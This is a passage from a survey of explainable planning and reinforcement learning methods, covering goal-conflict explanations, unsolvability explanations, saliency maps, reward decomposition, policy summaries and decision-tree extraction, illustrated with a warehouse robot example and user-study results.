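Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a browser tool for exploring conflicts between goals and tried it on six planning researchers from their own group. In a much larger test in 2022, reported in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues compared people who could ask about conflicts with people who could not. They collected 100 results for each of three tasks: planning a parent's afternoon, delivering parcels with limited fuel, and planning a Mars rover mission. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for finding combinations of goals with a high total.

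| Task | Conflicts | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 25 | significant throughout the 30 minutes |
| Parcel delivery | 37 | significant from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 102 | not significant |

The effect is probably real for the first two tasks, but it may be smaller than it looks. The researchers removed people who asked no questions from the explanation group, but could not do the same for people who had no way to ask. People who ignore an available tool may also put less effort into the task, so removing them would raise the group's average.

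Fouilhé and colleagues took it as established that conflict explanations help, and tested how best to deliver them. They gave 131 people a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Sixty-five chose from fixed questions and read answers built from templates. The other 66 could type questions in their own words or pick from suggestions, and language models translated between them and the program that computed the conflicts. Everyone had 15 minutes to find the best combination of goals.

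People with the language-model interface scored an average of 20.8 out of 27 points, compared with 20.5 for people with templates, and the difference was not significant. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the template group found the best combination. But the language-model group rated their interface significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier.

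They also asked half as many questions, about 11 each compared with 23. They didn't necessarily get less information, because one typed question could trigger many queries. For example, "Can I add any other goals?" checks every remaining goal. On average, their questions led to about 42 queries each.

Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group didn't show this pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more from the interface when they use it more. People who tried harder may also have both asked more and scored higher, although it's then unclear why the same didn't happen with templates.

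The ratings do not measure whether the explanations were correct. The researchers checked 100 questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly, but they did not check whether the language model summarised the conflicts accurately in its answers. With 224 conflicts, a summary could easily leave out the one that matters, and the user would have no way of noticing.

### When no plan exists

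Sometimes the planner finds no plan for the user's alternative. Suppose the warehouse user asks why the robot has to fold its arm in the 7-minute plan. The system now requires the short corridor and forbids folding, which makes the task unsolvable. Krarup and colleagues do not try to explain why no plan exists in such cases, though the user needs to understand this.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe several ways to explain why a task is unsolvable. A certificate is a formal proof that no plan exists. Another program can check it, but it is usually too complicated for an ordinary user. An excuse is a change to the task that would make it solvable, such as having the arm folded at the start. The user can infer the obstacle from this change.

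*Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) instead looks for an unreachable subgoal that every plan would need. It draws on psychological findings that people break long tasks into subgoals. The method simplifies the task until it has a solution, finds the subgoals that any solution must pass through, and then checks which of them become unreachable in less simplified versions. For the warehouse, the system could first lift the ban on folding. Every plan that uses the short corridor then passes through a state where the arm is folded. The robot can't reach that state once the ban is restored, so the explanation is that the short corridor requires a folded arm, which is impossible without folding. After two questions, the user has learned the precondition she was missing, without the planner having to infer her beliefs.

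### Tasks with continuous quantities

It's harder to explain why there is no plan in a hybrid system, which combines discrete choices with quantities that change continuously, such as a battery that drains as a robot drives. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid task whether a plan exists. When a planner finds no plan, the user can't tell whether her idea is impossible or the planner missed a plan that exists.

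*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, the doctoral thesis mentioned earlier for its approach to model reconciliation, also describes a system that answers contrastive questions by planning again, much as Krarup and colleagues do. The system then keeps tightening the limits on the alternative plan to find the best version the planner can produce, which makes the comparison fairer. If the planner finds no plan, the system calculates which states are reachable within a set bound. If none of them meets the goal, this proves that no plan exists within that bound, though a longer one might.

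To explain why a route fails, the system looks for an irreducible infeasible set, which is a group of numerical constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were removed. This makes it the numerical counterpart of a minimal unsolvable subset. Suppose a robot starts with 20% charge, has to drive 300 metres, uses 1% every 10 metres and must not run flat. It would need 30%, so the four constraints can't all hold. Changing any one of them could solve the problem, and the rest of the task model is irrelevant.

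*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) adapts the idea of necessary subgoals to hybrid planning. It finds the waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through, in order, by looking for the longest sequence common to all routes. These waypoints divide the task into stages, and the explanation is the first stage that the system can't complete. For example, if every route to a shelf went through a loading bay, the user might learn that the robot can reach the bay but won't have enough charge left to get to the shelf.

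### Whether the user accepts the planner's task model

A comparison is only as convincing as the task model behind it. Krarup and colleagues allow the user's model to differ from the planner's, as long as both use the same names for actions, facts and objects. But the user's questions can only add restrictions, and every plan she sees must also work in the planner's model. The warehouse user had in mind a 4-minute drive with the arm unfolded. The planner's model doesn't allow that plan, so the planner shows her a 7-minute plan she didn't suggest.

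The user may still learn what she needs from the second plan, which lists every action and its duration, so she can see that the robot would first spend 3 minutes folding its arm. Other disagreements are harder to spot. Suppose the planner's model wrongly included roadworks that raised the driving time through the short corridor from 4 minutes to 9. The comparison would then show 12 minutes for the corridor plan against 6 for the original. The user would see that the corridor is slow in the model, but not why. Even if she knew the roadworks had finished, she couldn't correct the error by adding a constraint. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that a user may end up rejecting every plan, and that the system can't detect when this has happened.

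How much this matters depends on why the user is asking. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish users whose model of the task differs from the planner's from users who have the right model but can't work through it as well as the planner. Explanations based on comparison or conflict mainly help users who have the right model.

Both needs seem to be common. In the 2022 study, Eifler and colleagues asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16% of the answers were requests for information about conflicts, and 14% were questions about the task itself, such as whether a truck could leave a package for another truck to collect. The balance may shift with experience. According to Krarup and colleagues, people working on an automated drilling system first asked mainly about the model, to check that it was right. Once they trusted it, they asked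 more about particular actions and alternatives. So the objection is strongest for new users, such as the warehouse user.

Comparison also has an advantage when the disagreement is about preferences. Model reconciliation tries to show that the robot's plan is optimal, which assumes that everyone agrees on what makes one plan better than another. But the user might prefer to keep robots out of the long corridor because it runs past a busy packing area. Her model of the robot is already correct, but she needs to know that the short corridor would take one minute longer so that she can decide whether the delay is worth it.

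## Reinforcement learning: explaining a single decision

All the planning methods above draw their explanations from a written task model, which a reinforcement learning system often lacks. Its policy is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to trace. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call this a black box, because even experts can't tell why the agent picks a particular action. Their example is a navigation system that sends someone on an odd route, perhaps just to avoid traffic, without giving a reason.

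Reinforcement learning researchers explain a decision by finding what drove it, without assuming that the decision was right. Model reconciliation justifies a plan already known to be optimal, but a learned policy may rest on bad reasons, and an explanation that exposes them is useful. The main methods explain a decision in terms of the agent's input, its sources of reward, the causal effects of its actions, or what it is likely to do next.

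### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that shows which regions influenced a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Their method blurs a small patch of the image, feeds the result to the network and measures how much the output changes. It does this at every fifth pixel across and down the screen. The score for position (i, j) is

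S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where I is the original image, I′ is the image with a blur at (i, j), and π gives the network's scores for the available actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot works from a camera image, and its network gives the long corridor a score of 2 and folding a score of 1. If blurring the arm changes these scores to 1 and 2, the arm's saliency is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. If blurring the battery light changes nothing, its saliency is 0. The user learns that the arm matters, as she did from the Shapley values, but she still doesn't learn that the short corridor requires folding. Squaring also removes the direction of each change, so the map doesn't show which action the arm favoured.

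To use the method, a researcher only has to alter the input and read the network's scores. It can also suggest things about an agent that are hard to see by watching it play. One agent won more than 95% of its games of Pong, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. Greydanus and colleagues first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed that, as the ball approached, the agent's choice depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this one predictable opponent.

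Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object to inferring an agent's strategy from a saliency map. They searched 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

They then tested three claims of this kind by changing the game instead of blurring the image. Blurring a patch can produce a picture that never occurs in the game, so the network's response may not reflect its normal behaviour. Moving an object inside the game avoids this problem.

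In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel that the ball has opened, but a test in which the wall moved sideways did not support the idea that the agent aims at tunnels. If it did, the highlight should have followed the tunnel. The highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern.

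The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps highlighted the score on the screen. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random, fixed or falling numbers, or reset it to zero at intervals. These changes worsened the agent's performance by different amounts, but the highlight on the score barely changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how it affected the agent.

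The third claim came from watching the maps, which seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency were weak, positive for some enemies and negative for others. Moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses well but can't confirm them. Their experiments support this. They don't show how often claims based on saliency maps are wrong, because the researchers chose the three claims themselves and tested one type of agent on two games. The Breakout test is also demanding, since an agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on one side would fail it.

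Saliency research has continued since then. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods that alter the image in different ways, such as by covering patches, blurring them or applying random masks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the blurring method to a layer inside the network to diagnose agents. This is closer to the exploratory use that Atrey and colleagues recommend.

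### Splitting the reward by source

The action value of −7 for folding the arm mixes folding time with driving time. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping such parts separate. The designer divides the reward into meaningful types before training, and the agent learns an action value Q_c for each type c. The ordinary action value is their sum:

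Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the method subtracts the values for each type.

| Source of reward | Take the long corridor | Fold the arm, then take the short corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| Folding | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Total | −6 | −7 | +1 |

The long corridor is worse by 2 for driving and better by 3 for folding, so it wins by 1.

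A full list of differences can be long. The reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2, for example, has more than ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two sets of reasons:

- The **positive set** is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.
- The **negative set** is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every advantage in the positive set necessary. To find it, the method removes the smallest advantage from the positive set and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh what is left.

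In the warehouse, the disadvantages add up to 2, and folding alone outweighs them because 3 > 2. Without folding, the positive set is empty and totals 0, so the negative set needs only driving. With only two types of reward, the explanation is no shorter than the table. But if the reward also covered battery use, where the long corridor was worse by 0.4, and floor wear, where it was better by 0.1, the disadvantages would total 2.4. Folding would still outweigh them, and the explanation would leave out both of the added types.

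This answer is much more useful to the user than a saliency map because she learns that the alternative would have saved 2 minutes of driving but added 3 minutes of folding. But she doesn't learn that the folding is necessary, so she may think the robot could have skipped it. The system also has to interpret her question. Driving into the short corridor with the arm unfolded isn't an available action, so the comparison has to start with folding.

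The explanation is accurate only if the separate values describe what the agent will do. HRA, an earlier algorithm designed to speed up learning, updates each value as if that type of reward alone determined the agent's later actions. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure that would have ended the game, but it kept walking into a wall. HRA had calculated the value for gold as if the agent would go and collect gold after hitting the wall, and the value for treasure as if it would come back for the treasure. The total was therefore higher for walking into the wall than for taking the treasure.

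Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by choosing the next action with the best total value and using that action to update every component. They proved that, with values stored in a table, this method converges to an optimal policy and to the correct value for each type of reward.

They also applied the method to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Close to the landing site, its decisions depended mostly on rewards for low speed and for being near the pad, which designers add to make learning easier. The penalty for crashing had almost no influence. An engineer would want to know this, because an agent that pursues the added rewards may not pursue the real objective. The evidence comes from case studies aimed at experts, so it doesn't show whether ordinary users would benefit.

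Reward decomposition requires a reward that divides into meaningful parts, and someone has to divide it before training. It doesn't show which parts of the state matter for each type of reward. To address this, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) computes a separate saliency map for each reward type, and *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns causal factors behind the reward components. Reward decomposition also doesn't show which training experiences produced each value. In a 2022 survey, Milani, Topin and colleagues suggest adding this information so that people can act on the explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the method with summaries of the whole policy.

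### Minimal explanations with a full task model

The idea of a minimal sufficient explanation is ten years older. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, base their explanations on how often a policy leads to each rewarded situation. They multiply each situation's reward by the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. These terms add up to the policy's value. The explanation consists of the fewest terms needed to show that the chosen action is better than every other action, even if each omitted term had the lowest possible reward.

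Suppose the warehouse calculation stops when the robot arrives. The long corridor then has a driving term of −6 and a folding term of 0. If the explanation includes only the folding term, we must assume the worst value for driving, which is also −6. The total of −6 is still better than −7, so the folding term is sufficient, as it was for Juozapaitis and colleagues.

The two methods can also give different explanations. If the warehouse had a third route that took 10 minutes, the worst driving reward would be −10. The folding term alone would no longer be enough, and the explanation would need both terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues criticise this worst-case assumption as pessimistic and prefer to use the values the agent actually predicted. Their explanation is shorter, but it compares only two actions, whereas the older one covers all the alternatives.

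Khan and colleagues tested their method on a system that advises students on which courses to take. Of 182 explanations, 134 needed only one of four possible terms and the rest needed two. In a second system, which helps people with dementia wash their hands, explanations needed at most 6 of 19 terms. They tended to be longer when the second-best action was almost as good as the best.

The system puts the terms into fixed sentences. For example, a student reads that a pair of courses is likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", which is as high as for any other choice. In a study with 37 students, participants said they could understand 59% of the explanations without any other information. They disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations at first, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 cases. Many asked why the recommended courses were better than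 the ones they preferred, so Khan and colleagues extended the system to compare the two.

This method needs the complete task model, including the probability of every outcome. The course adviser's probabilities came from the records of 14,000 students. The adviser is a planner by Baier and colleagues' definition. An agent that learns directly from experience usually has no such probabilities, and if it works from pixels, it may not have meaningful state features either.

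### Causal models of actions and outcomes

A difference in reward doesn't show how an action leads to it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph called an action influence model to show this. Its nodes are features of the state. Each arrow runs from one feature to another that it affects, and is labelled with the action that produces the effect. The designer draws the graph by hand, and during training the system uses the agent's experience to fit equations that estimate the size of each effect.

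A full explanation follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. A shorter version keeps only the first and last steps. For a "why not?" question, the system uses the equations to simulate the other action and reports the differences. In Madumal and colleagues' example from the strategy game StarCraft II, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The answer is that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

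In the warehouse, the designer could draw an arrow from "arm folded" to "at the shelf" and label it with the short corridor. The system could then tell the user that the short corridor gets the robot to the shelf only if its arm is folded, and that the arm is not folded. This explanation gives her the fact she was missing, but only because the designer already knew it and put it in the graph, which amounts to writing part of a task model. Milani and colleagues mention later methods that learn the structure of the graph.

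The graph also describes how actions affect the environment, which isn't necessarily how the network chooses between them. As a check, Madumal and colleagues used the fitted equations to predict the agent's next action in six tasks. With linear equations, the predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot.

They then ran a user study with StarCraft, the task where the predictions were most accurate. They divided 120 people into four groups of 30 and showed each person five clips of an agent playing. People in three of the groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

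| What the group received | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Explanations that name a relevant feature | 8.97 |
| No explanations | 8.53 |

The group given the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than the group given no explanations (p = 0.006) and the group told a relevant feature (p = 0.034). The group given the more detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than either. None of the explanations had a significant effect on trust.

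The benefit is real but modest, as the highest group scored 2.4 points more than the lowest, or slightly more than one extra correct prediction. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations learned very little about the agent from the videos.

### Forecasts of what will follow

Another approach is to describe what is likely to happen after each action. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split an action value by time:

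Q(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γO₁(s, a) + γ²O₂(s, a) + …

Here O_h is the reward expected h steps after the action, if the agent follows its policy from then on. In the warehouse, taking the long corridor gives a single reward of −6, while folding the arm gives −3 and then −4 on the next step. The method can also forecast events, with O_h as the probability that the event happens at step h. The user could then see that the robot would fold its arm first and take the short corridor next.

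To learn the forecasts, the system estimates the expected total over one step, two steps and so on, up to a fixed limit. The difference between one total and the next, adjusted for discounting, gives the expected outcome at the added step. The system can learn from exploratory actions, so it can also forecast the outcomes of actions the policy wouldn't choose. It needs experience of the environment but not the transition probabilities. An earlier method, from 2018, needed those probabilities. It compared the most likely path under the policy with one the user expected, and ignored less likely outcomes.

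Ruggeri and colleagues tried the method on a simulated taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi picking up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and dropping them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger at step 18 or later. Comparing the two forecasts reveals a threshold in the policy that would be difficult to find from a single action value.

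They conclude that the forecasts are accurate enough to trust because the average errors are very small, but the largest errors are more worrying. Across repeated runs, the largest error in a forecast probability averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, depending on the event, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. A contrastive explanation depends on the forecasts for actions the policy didn't choose, so it could sometimes be badly wrong. The method has also been tested only on the taxi task, without a user study.

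Even with a perfect forecast, the warehouse user would know only that the robot would fold its arm before taking the short corridor, not whether it had to. The other forecasting methods Saulières describes, which predict the next several rewards or show where the agent is likely to go, have the same limitation.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, combine forecasts with separate sources of reward. Alongside the policy, they train a model for each source, such as a goal or a hazard, to estimate how strongly it affects a given state. When the user suggests another action, a simulator produces the path the agent would take and the path that starts with the user's action. The system compares each source's influence along both paths and describes the main difference in words, for example that one path passes close to dangerous obstacles.

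In one study, 81 people saw an agent move through a small grid and predicted whether it would go up or down. Of those who received these explanations, 86% got both scored predictions right, significantly more than the 55% of those who received none. The figure was 63% for people shown heat maps of the agent's values and 67% for those shown average action values, but neither differed significantly from the 86%, with only about 20 people in each group. The new explanations also named the dangerous objects, which was the main thing participants needed to know, so the study doesn't show how much the influence models themselves contributed.

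The influences also may not match the agent's reasons. Each model learns as if the agent were trying to reach that model's source of reward, even when the source is a hazard, so it measures how easily the agent could reach the hazard rather than how likely it is to do so. Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar flaw in HRA. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the models to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were right 72% of the time, or 76% with a trained classifier. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. The explanations are therefore more reliable near goals and hazards than elsewhere in the grid.

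## Reinforcement learning: explaining a whole policy

A global explanation describes an agent's behaviour as a whole. A user learns little about what the agent will do next week from an explanation of one decision. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, argue that people often need a broader picture, for example to choose between two agents or to know when to take over from a self-driving car. The warehouse user can ask about the long corridor afterwards, but her manager, who has to decide whether the robot can work unsupervised at night, needs to know how it behaves when its battery runs low or a pallet blocks its way.

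Researchers explain a whole policy in two ways. They can leave the policy as it is and describe it with clips, rules or diagrams, or produce a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program.

### Selecting the moments that matter

The simplest description is a recording of the agent at work, but most of a recording is uneventful and few people would sit through hours of it. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm picks out short clips instead. It scores each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

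I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. The first two rows below use the warehouse robot's action values from earlier. The third adds a state in which the battery is nearly flat, recharging takes 30 minutes, and a robot that sets off anyway loses two hours waiting for rescue.

| State | Best action | Worst action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
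| Arm unfolded | long corridor, −6 | fold the arm, −7 | 1 |
| Arm folded | short corridor, −4 | long corridor, −6 | 2 |
| Battery nearly flat | recharge first, −36 | set off, −120 | 84 |

A one-clip summary would show the robot with a nearly flat battery. The choice that puzzled the warehouse user has the lowest score, because a mistake there wastes only a minute.

In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran the agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five highest-scoring moments. They showed each as a 40-step clip so that viewers could see what came before and after. The top moments may all look alike, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary, instead of the lowest-scoring one, and keeps whichever scores higher.

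Because the score depends on the worst available action, it can flag states where no sensible agent would go wrong. If the robot passes the top of a staircase on every trip, that state gets a very high score because driving off the edge would be a disaster. The score also depends on the agent's action values, so a badly trained agent may not recognise an important state. If the robot had never learned that a flat battery is a problem, its two values would be close together and the summary would omit the clip. Amir and Amir acknowledge both weaknesses.

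### What people learn from summaries

Amir and Amir tested the clips on three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

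In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice were about five times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat the basic version only on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS gave its clearest advantage over random clips when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, but people were no more confident in those choices. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it left out.

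Picking the better of two agents is easier than predicting what one will do. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in nine states that its summary didn't show (*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*). They designed one kind of summary for people who work out the agent's goal and predict actions that would serve it, and another for people who assume that the agent acts as it did in similar states.

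| Task | Random guessing | Goal-based summary | Similarity-based summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing HIV drugs | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Moving around a grid | 20% | 37% | 38% |

People's predictions were better than chance but wrong more often than right. Computer models that used the reasoning method each summary assumed got 67% to 100% of the same predictions right. On the grid, the 20 people who described working out the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described comparing states. How people reasoned seems to have mattered more than which summary they saw, although those who worked out the goal may also have paid more attention.

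A more recent approach replaces the clips with text. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, converted 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into written descriptions and had a language model summarise the patterns. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a study of 192 people, using three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. Although 75.5% of participants preferred the text, their accuracy in matching a summary to a video of the right agent did not differ significantly between text and clips for any of the agents. Readers of the text were still significantly more confident when the agent could see only the squares near it.

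Six reinforcement learning researchers also checked the summaries against two-minute videos they had watched. The summaries scored 0.82 for correctness, with half marks for partial agreement. Some of the statements that lost marks may be true of behaviour the videos didn't show, but others look invented. One summary included the statement that the agent often checks for walls, and every researcher who checked that summary rejected it.

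### Rules, graphs and state machines

A rule states the generalisation that viewers would otherwise have to draw from a clip of the agent in one situation. Hayes and Shah (2017) compared reviewing a robot's behaviour to debugging software, as Amir and Amir recount, and let users question the robot about it. A user might ask, "When do you take the short corridor?" The system collects the states in which the policy takes that action, looks for a short combination of predefined conditions that fits them, and puts the result into a template sentence: "I take the short corridor when my arm is folded." This is close to what the warehouse user needs, but she still can't tell whether the corridor requires a folded arm or the robot merely prefers one.

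Topin and Veloso (2019) drew the whole policy as a diagram they called an abstract policy graph. According to Saulières, each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action and similar features matter. Each arrow shows how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. A user can follow the arrows to see what the agent will probably do several steps ahead, which a single rule doesn't show.

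The probability on an arrow is an average over the states in the group. Suppose a group contains 100 equally common states, and the robot always gets stuck after 10 of them and never after the others. The graph would show a 10% risk of getting stuck for the whole group, and the user couldn't tell that all the risk comes from those 10 states.

Some agents also act on memory. If the robot had no sensor in its arm, it would have to remember whether it had folded the arm. Recurrent neural networks store this memory as a long list of numbers that change at every step. Koul and colleagues (2019) and Danesh and colleagues (2021) converted these networks into Moore machines, which have a limited number of memory states and one action for each. The robot's machine might have one memory state for "not folded yet", in which the robot takes the long corridor, and another for "folded", in which it takes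 the short one.

### Training a decision tree to copy a network

The second approach produces a policy that people can read directly. Saulières lists 88 works of this broad kind, of which 54 learn a readable policy from the start and 34 copy an existing policy into a readable form. The copies include the graphs and state machines above, but decision trees are the most common. A tree is a series of questions about the state, such as "Is the arm folded?", and each final branch, or leaf, gives an action.

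The obvious way to copy a network is to record what it does and train a tree on the recordings. But the tree will make small mistakes, which lead it into states the network never visited and for which it has no examples. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this in four steps:

1. Run the network and record its action in each state it visits.
2. Train a copy on these records.
3. Run the copy, and record what the network would have done in each state the copy visits.
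4. Add the new records to the old ones, train another copy, and repeat.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted this method to trees as the VIPER algorithm. Unlike DAgger, which treats all mistakes as equally bad, VIPER weights each state by the value of following the network minus the value of the worst action. If the network always takes its highest-valued action, this weight equals the HIGHLIGHTS score. In the warehouse, VIPER would therefore be 84 times as likely to pick a given record of a nearly flat battery for training as a given record of an unfolded arm.

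The weighting makes the trees much smaller. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves), while DAgger needed 7,967. Both used features such as the ball's position and speed, not the screen image. A tree with one question and two leaves was enough to balance a pole on a cart. The tree for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

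Trees are also easier to verify. Bastani and colleagues trained a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball from hitting the floor. They gave a logic solver the tree and the physics of the game, and had it search for any start in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would not bounce back up. If there is none, the ball always returns to the upper half, so the tree never loses.

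The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, although the decision tree controlling the paddle had played perfectly in ordinary testing. Adding a question at the top of the tree fixed this, and the solver then proved that the new tree never loses.

### Searching for a program

A short program can express calculations that a decision tree can only approximate with many branches. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program whose outputs were close to the network's. At each step, the search tried programs similar in structure to the current one, adjusted their numbers and kept the closest match. As in DAgger, it also ran the current program on the track and added the situations the car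 met to the comparison.

One resulting program controls acceleration using only 2 of the 29 available sensors. It essentially sets a target engine speed of 0.44 (on the simulator's scale) if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The rest of the program is a standard formula from control engineering, which adjusts the acceleration according to the gap between the actual and target engine speeds, how that gap has built up, and how fast it is changing.

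The researchers supplied this formula in advance by giving the search an outline of what the program should look like. Without the outline, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap. The result is readable partly because of what the designer already knew, as with the causal graphs that Madumal and colleagues drew by hand.

The programs drove more slowly than the network, by 13% on one track and 45% on a harder one. But they completed laps on four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the programs' restricted form. The programs' more cautious driving could also be the reason, and the experiment doesn't test this with a network trained to drive cautiously.

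### Limiting the size of a tree

VIPER doesn't guarantee that its tree is the best of its size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a better trade-off between size and performance is possible. *SPOT* (2025) also looks for good trees within a fixed limit on depth or number of leaves. Finding such a tree is harder than fitting one to a fixed set of examples, because changing one question can change which states the agent visits afterwards. For instance, if the change makes the robot fold its arm, the tree's rule for a folded arm starts to matter.

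Another option is to shrink a tree after training. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe that extracted trees are often still too complex to understand. Their method generates possible edits based on the tree's structure and how it is used, runs each edited tree to measure its reward, and keeps an auditable record of the changes. On standard control tasks and simulated robots, the trees became simpler while their performance stayed high.

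A size limit is not a guarantee of correctness. The 31-node Pong tree was small and still had a losing position.

### Whether a readable policy has to perform worse

Verma and colleagues' slower lap times suggest that making a policy readable worsens its performance, but the pole-balancing tree lost no performance. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) investigated this on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They trained about 40,000 simple copies of expert networks on 16 tasks. The copies included decision trees, linear formulas and very small neural networks.

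On simple control tasks, the copies almost always matched the experts. In a simulated moon landing, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. Only fairly simple copies solved Pong, perhaps because their simplicity prevented overfitting. But on the simulated robots and Atari games, the copies did worse than the experts on average, and none solved Seaquest, a game with 180 state features.

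So readable policies don't always perform worse, but good ones are harder to find for complicated tasks. The Seaquest result suggests that someone who needs a policy for a task that complex can't count on getting a readable one by this method. The game may still have a readable solution, since every policy in the study was a copy and the trees came in nominal sizes of only 4 to 128 nodes.

### Whether a large tree is readable

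The 9,757-node tree for the running robot has about 4,900 leaves, too many for anyone to take in. But if the tree is balanced, a person can trace any one decision by answering 12 or 13 questions. Kohler and colleagues draw on Zachary Lipton's distinction between following a single decision and reading the whole policy.

They translated every policy into plain Python code in the same style and measured two things separately, without human readers. The time a computer took to choose an action stood in for how hard a decision is to follow, and the size of the code stood in for how hard the whole policy is to read. Trees were easier to read than neural networks when measured by time, but a small network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The type of policy with the best balance of reward and readability varied by task. A small network was best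 for the moon landing, and a tree was best for Pong.

These results undermine the common assumption that any tree is readable and any network isn't, but they are weaker evidence about what people understand. Someone could work through the multiplications in a tiny network and get the right action without learning why it is right, whereas a warehouse worker would understand the question "Is the arm folded?" Kohler and colleagues point out that their measures agree with earlier user studies, but those studies mostly concerned classifiers, not agents that act over time.

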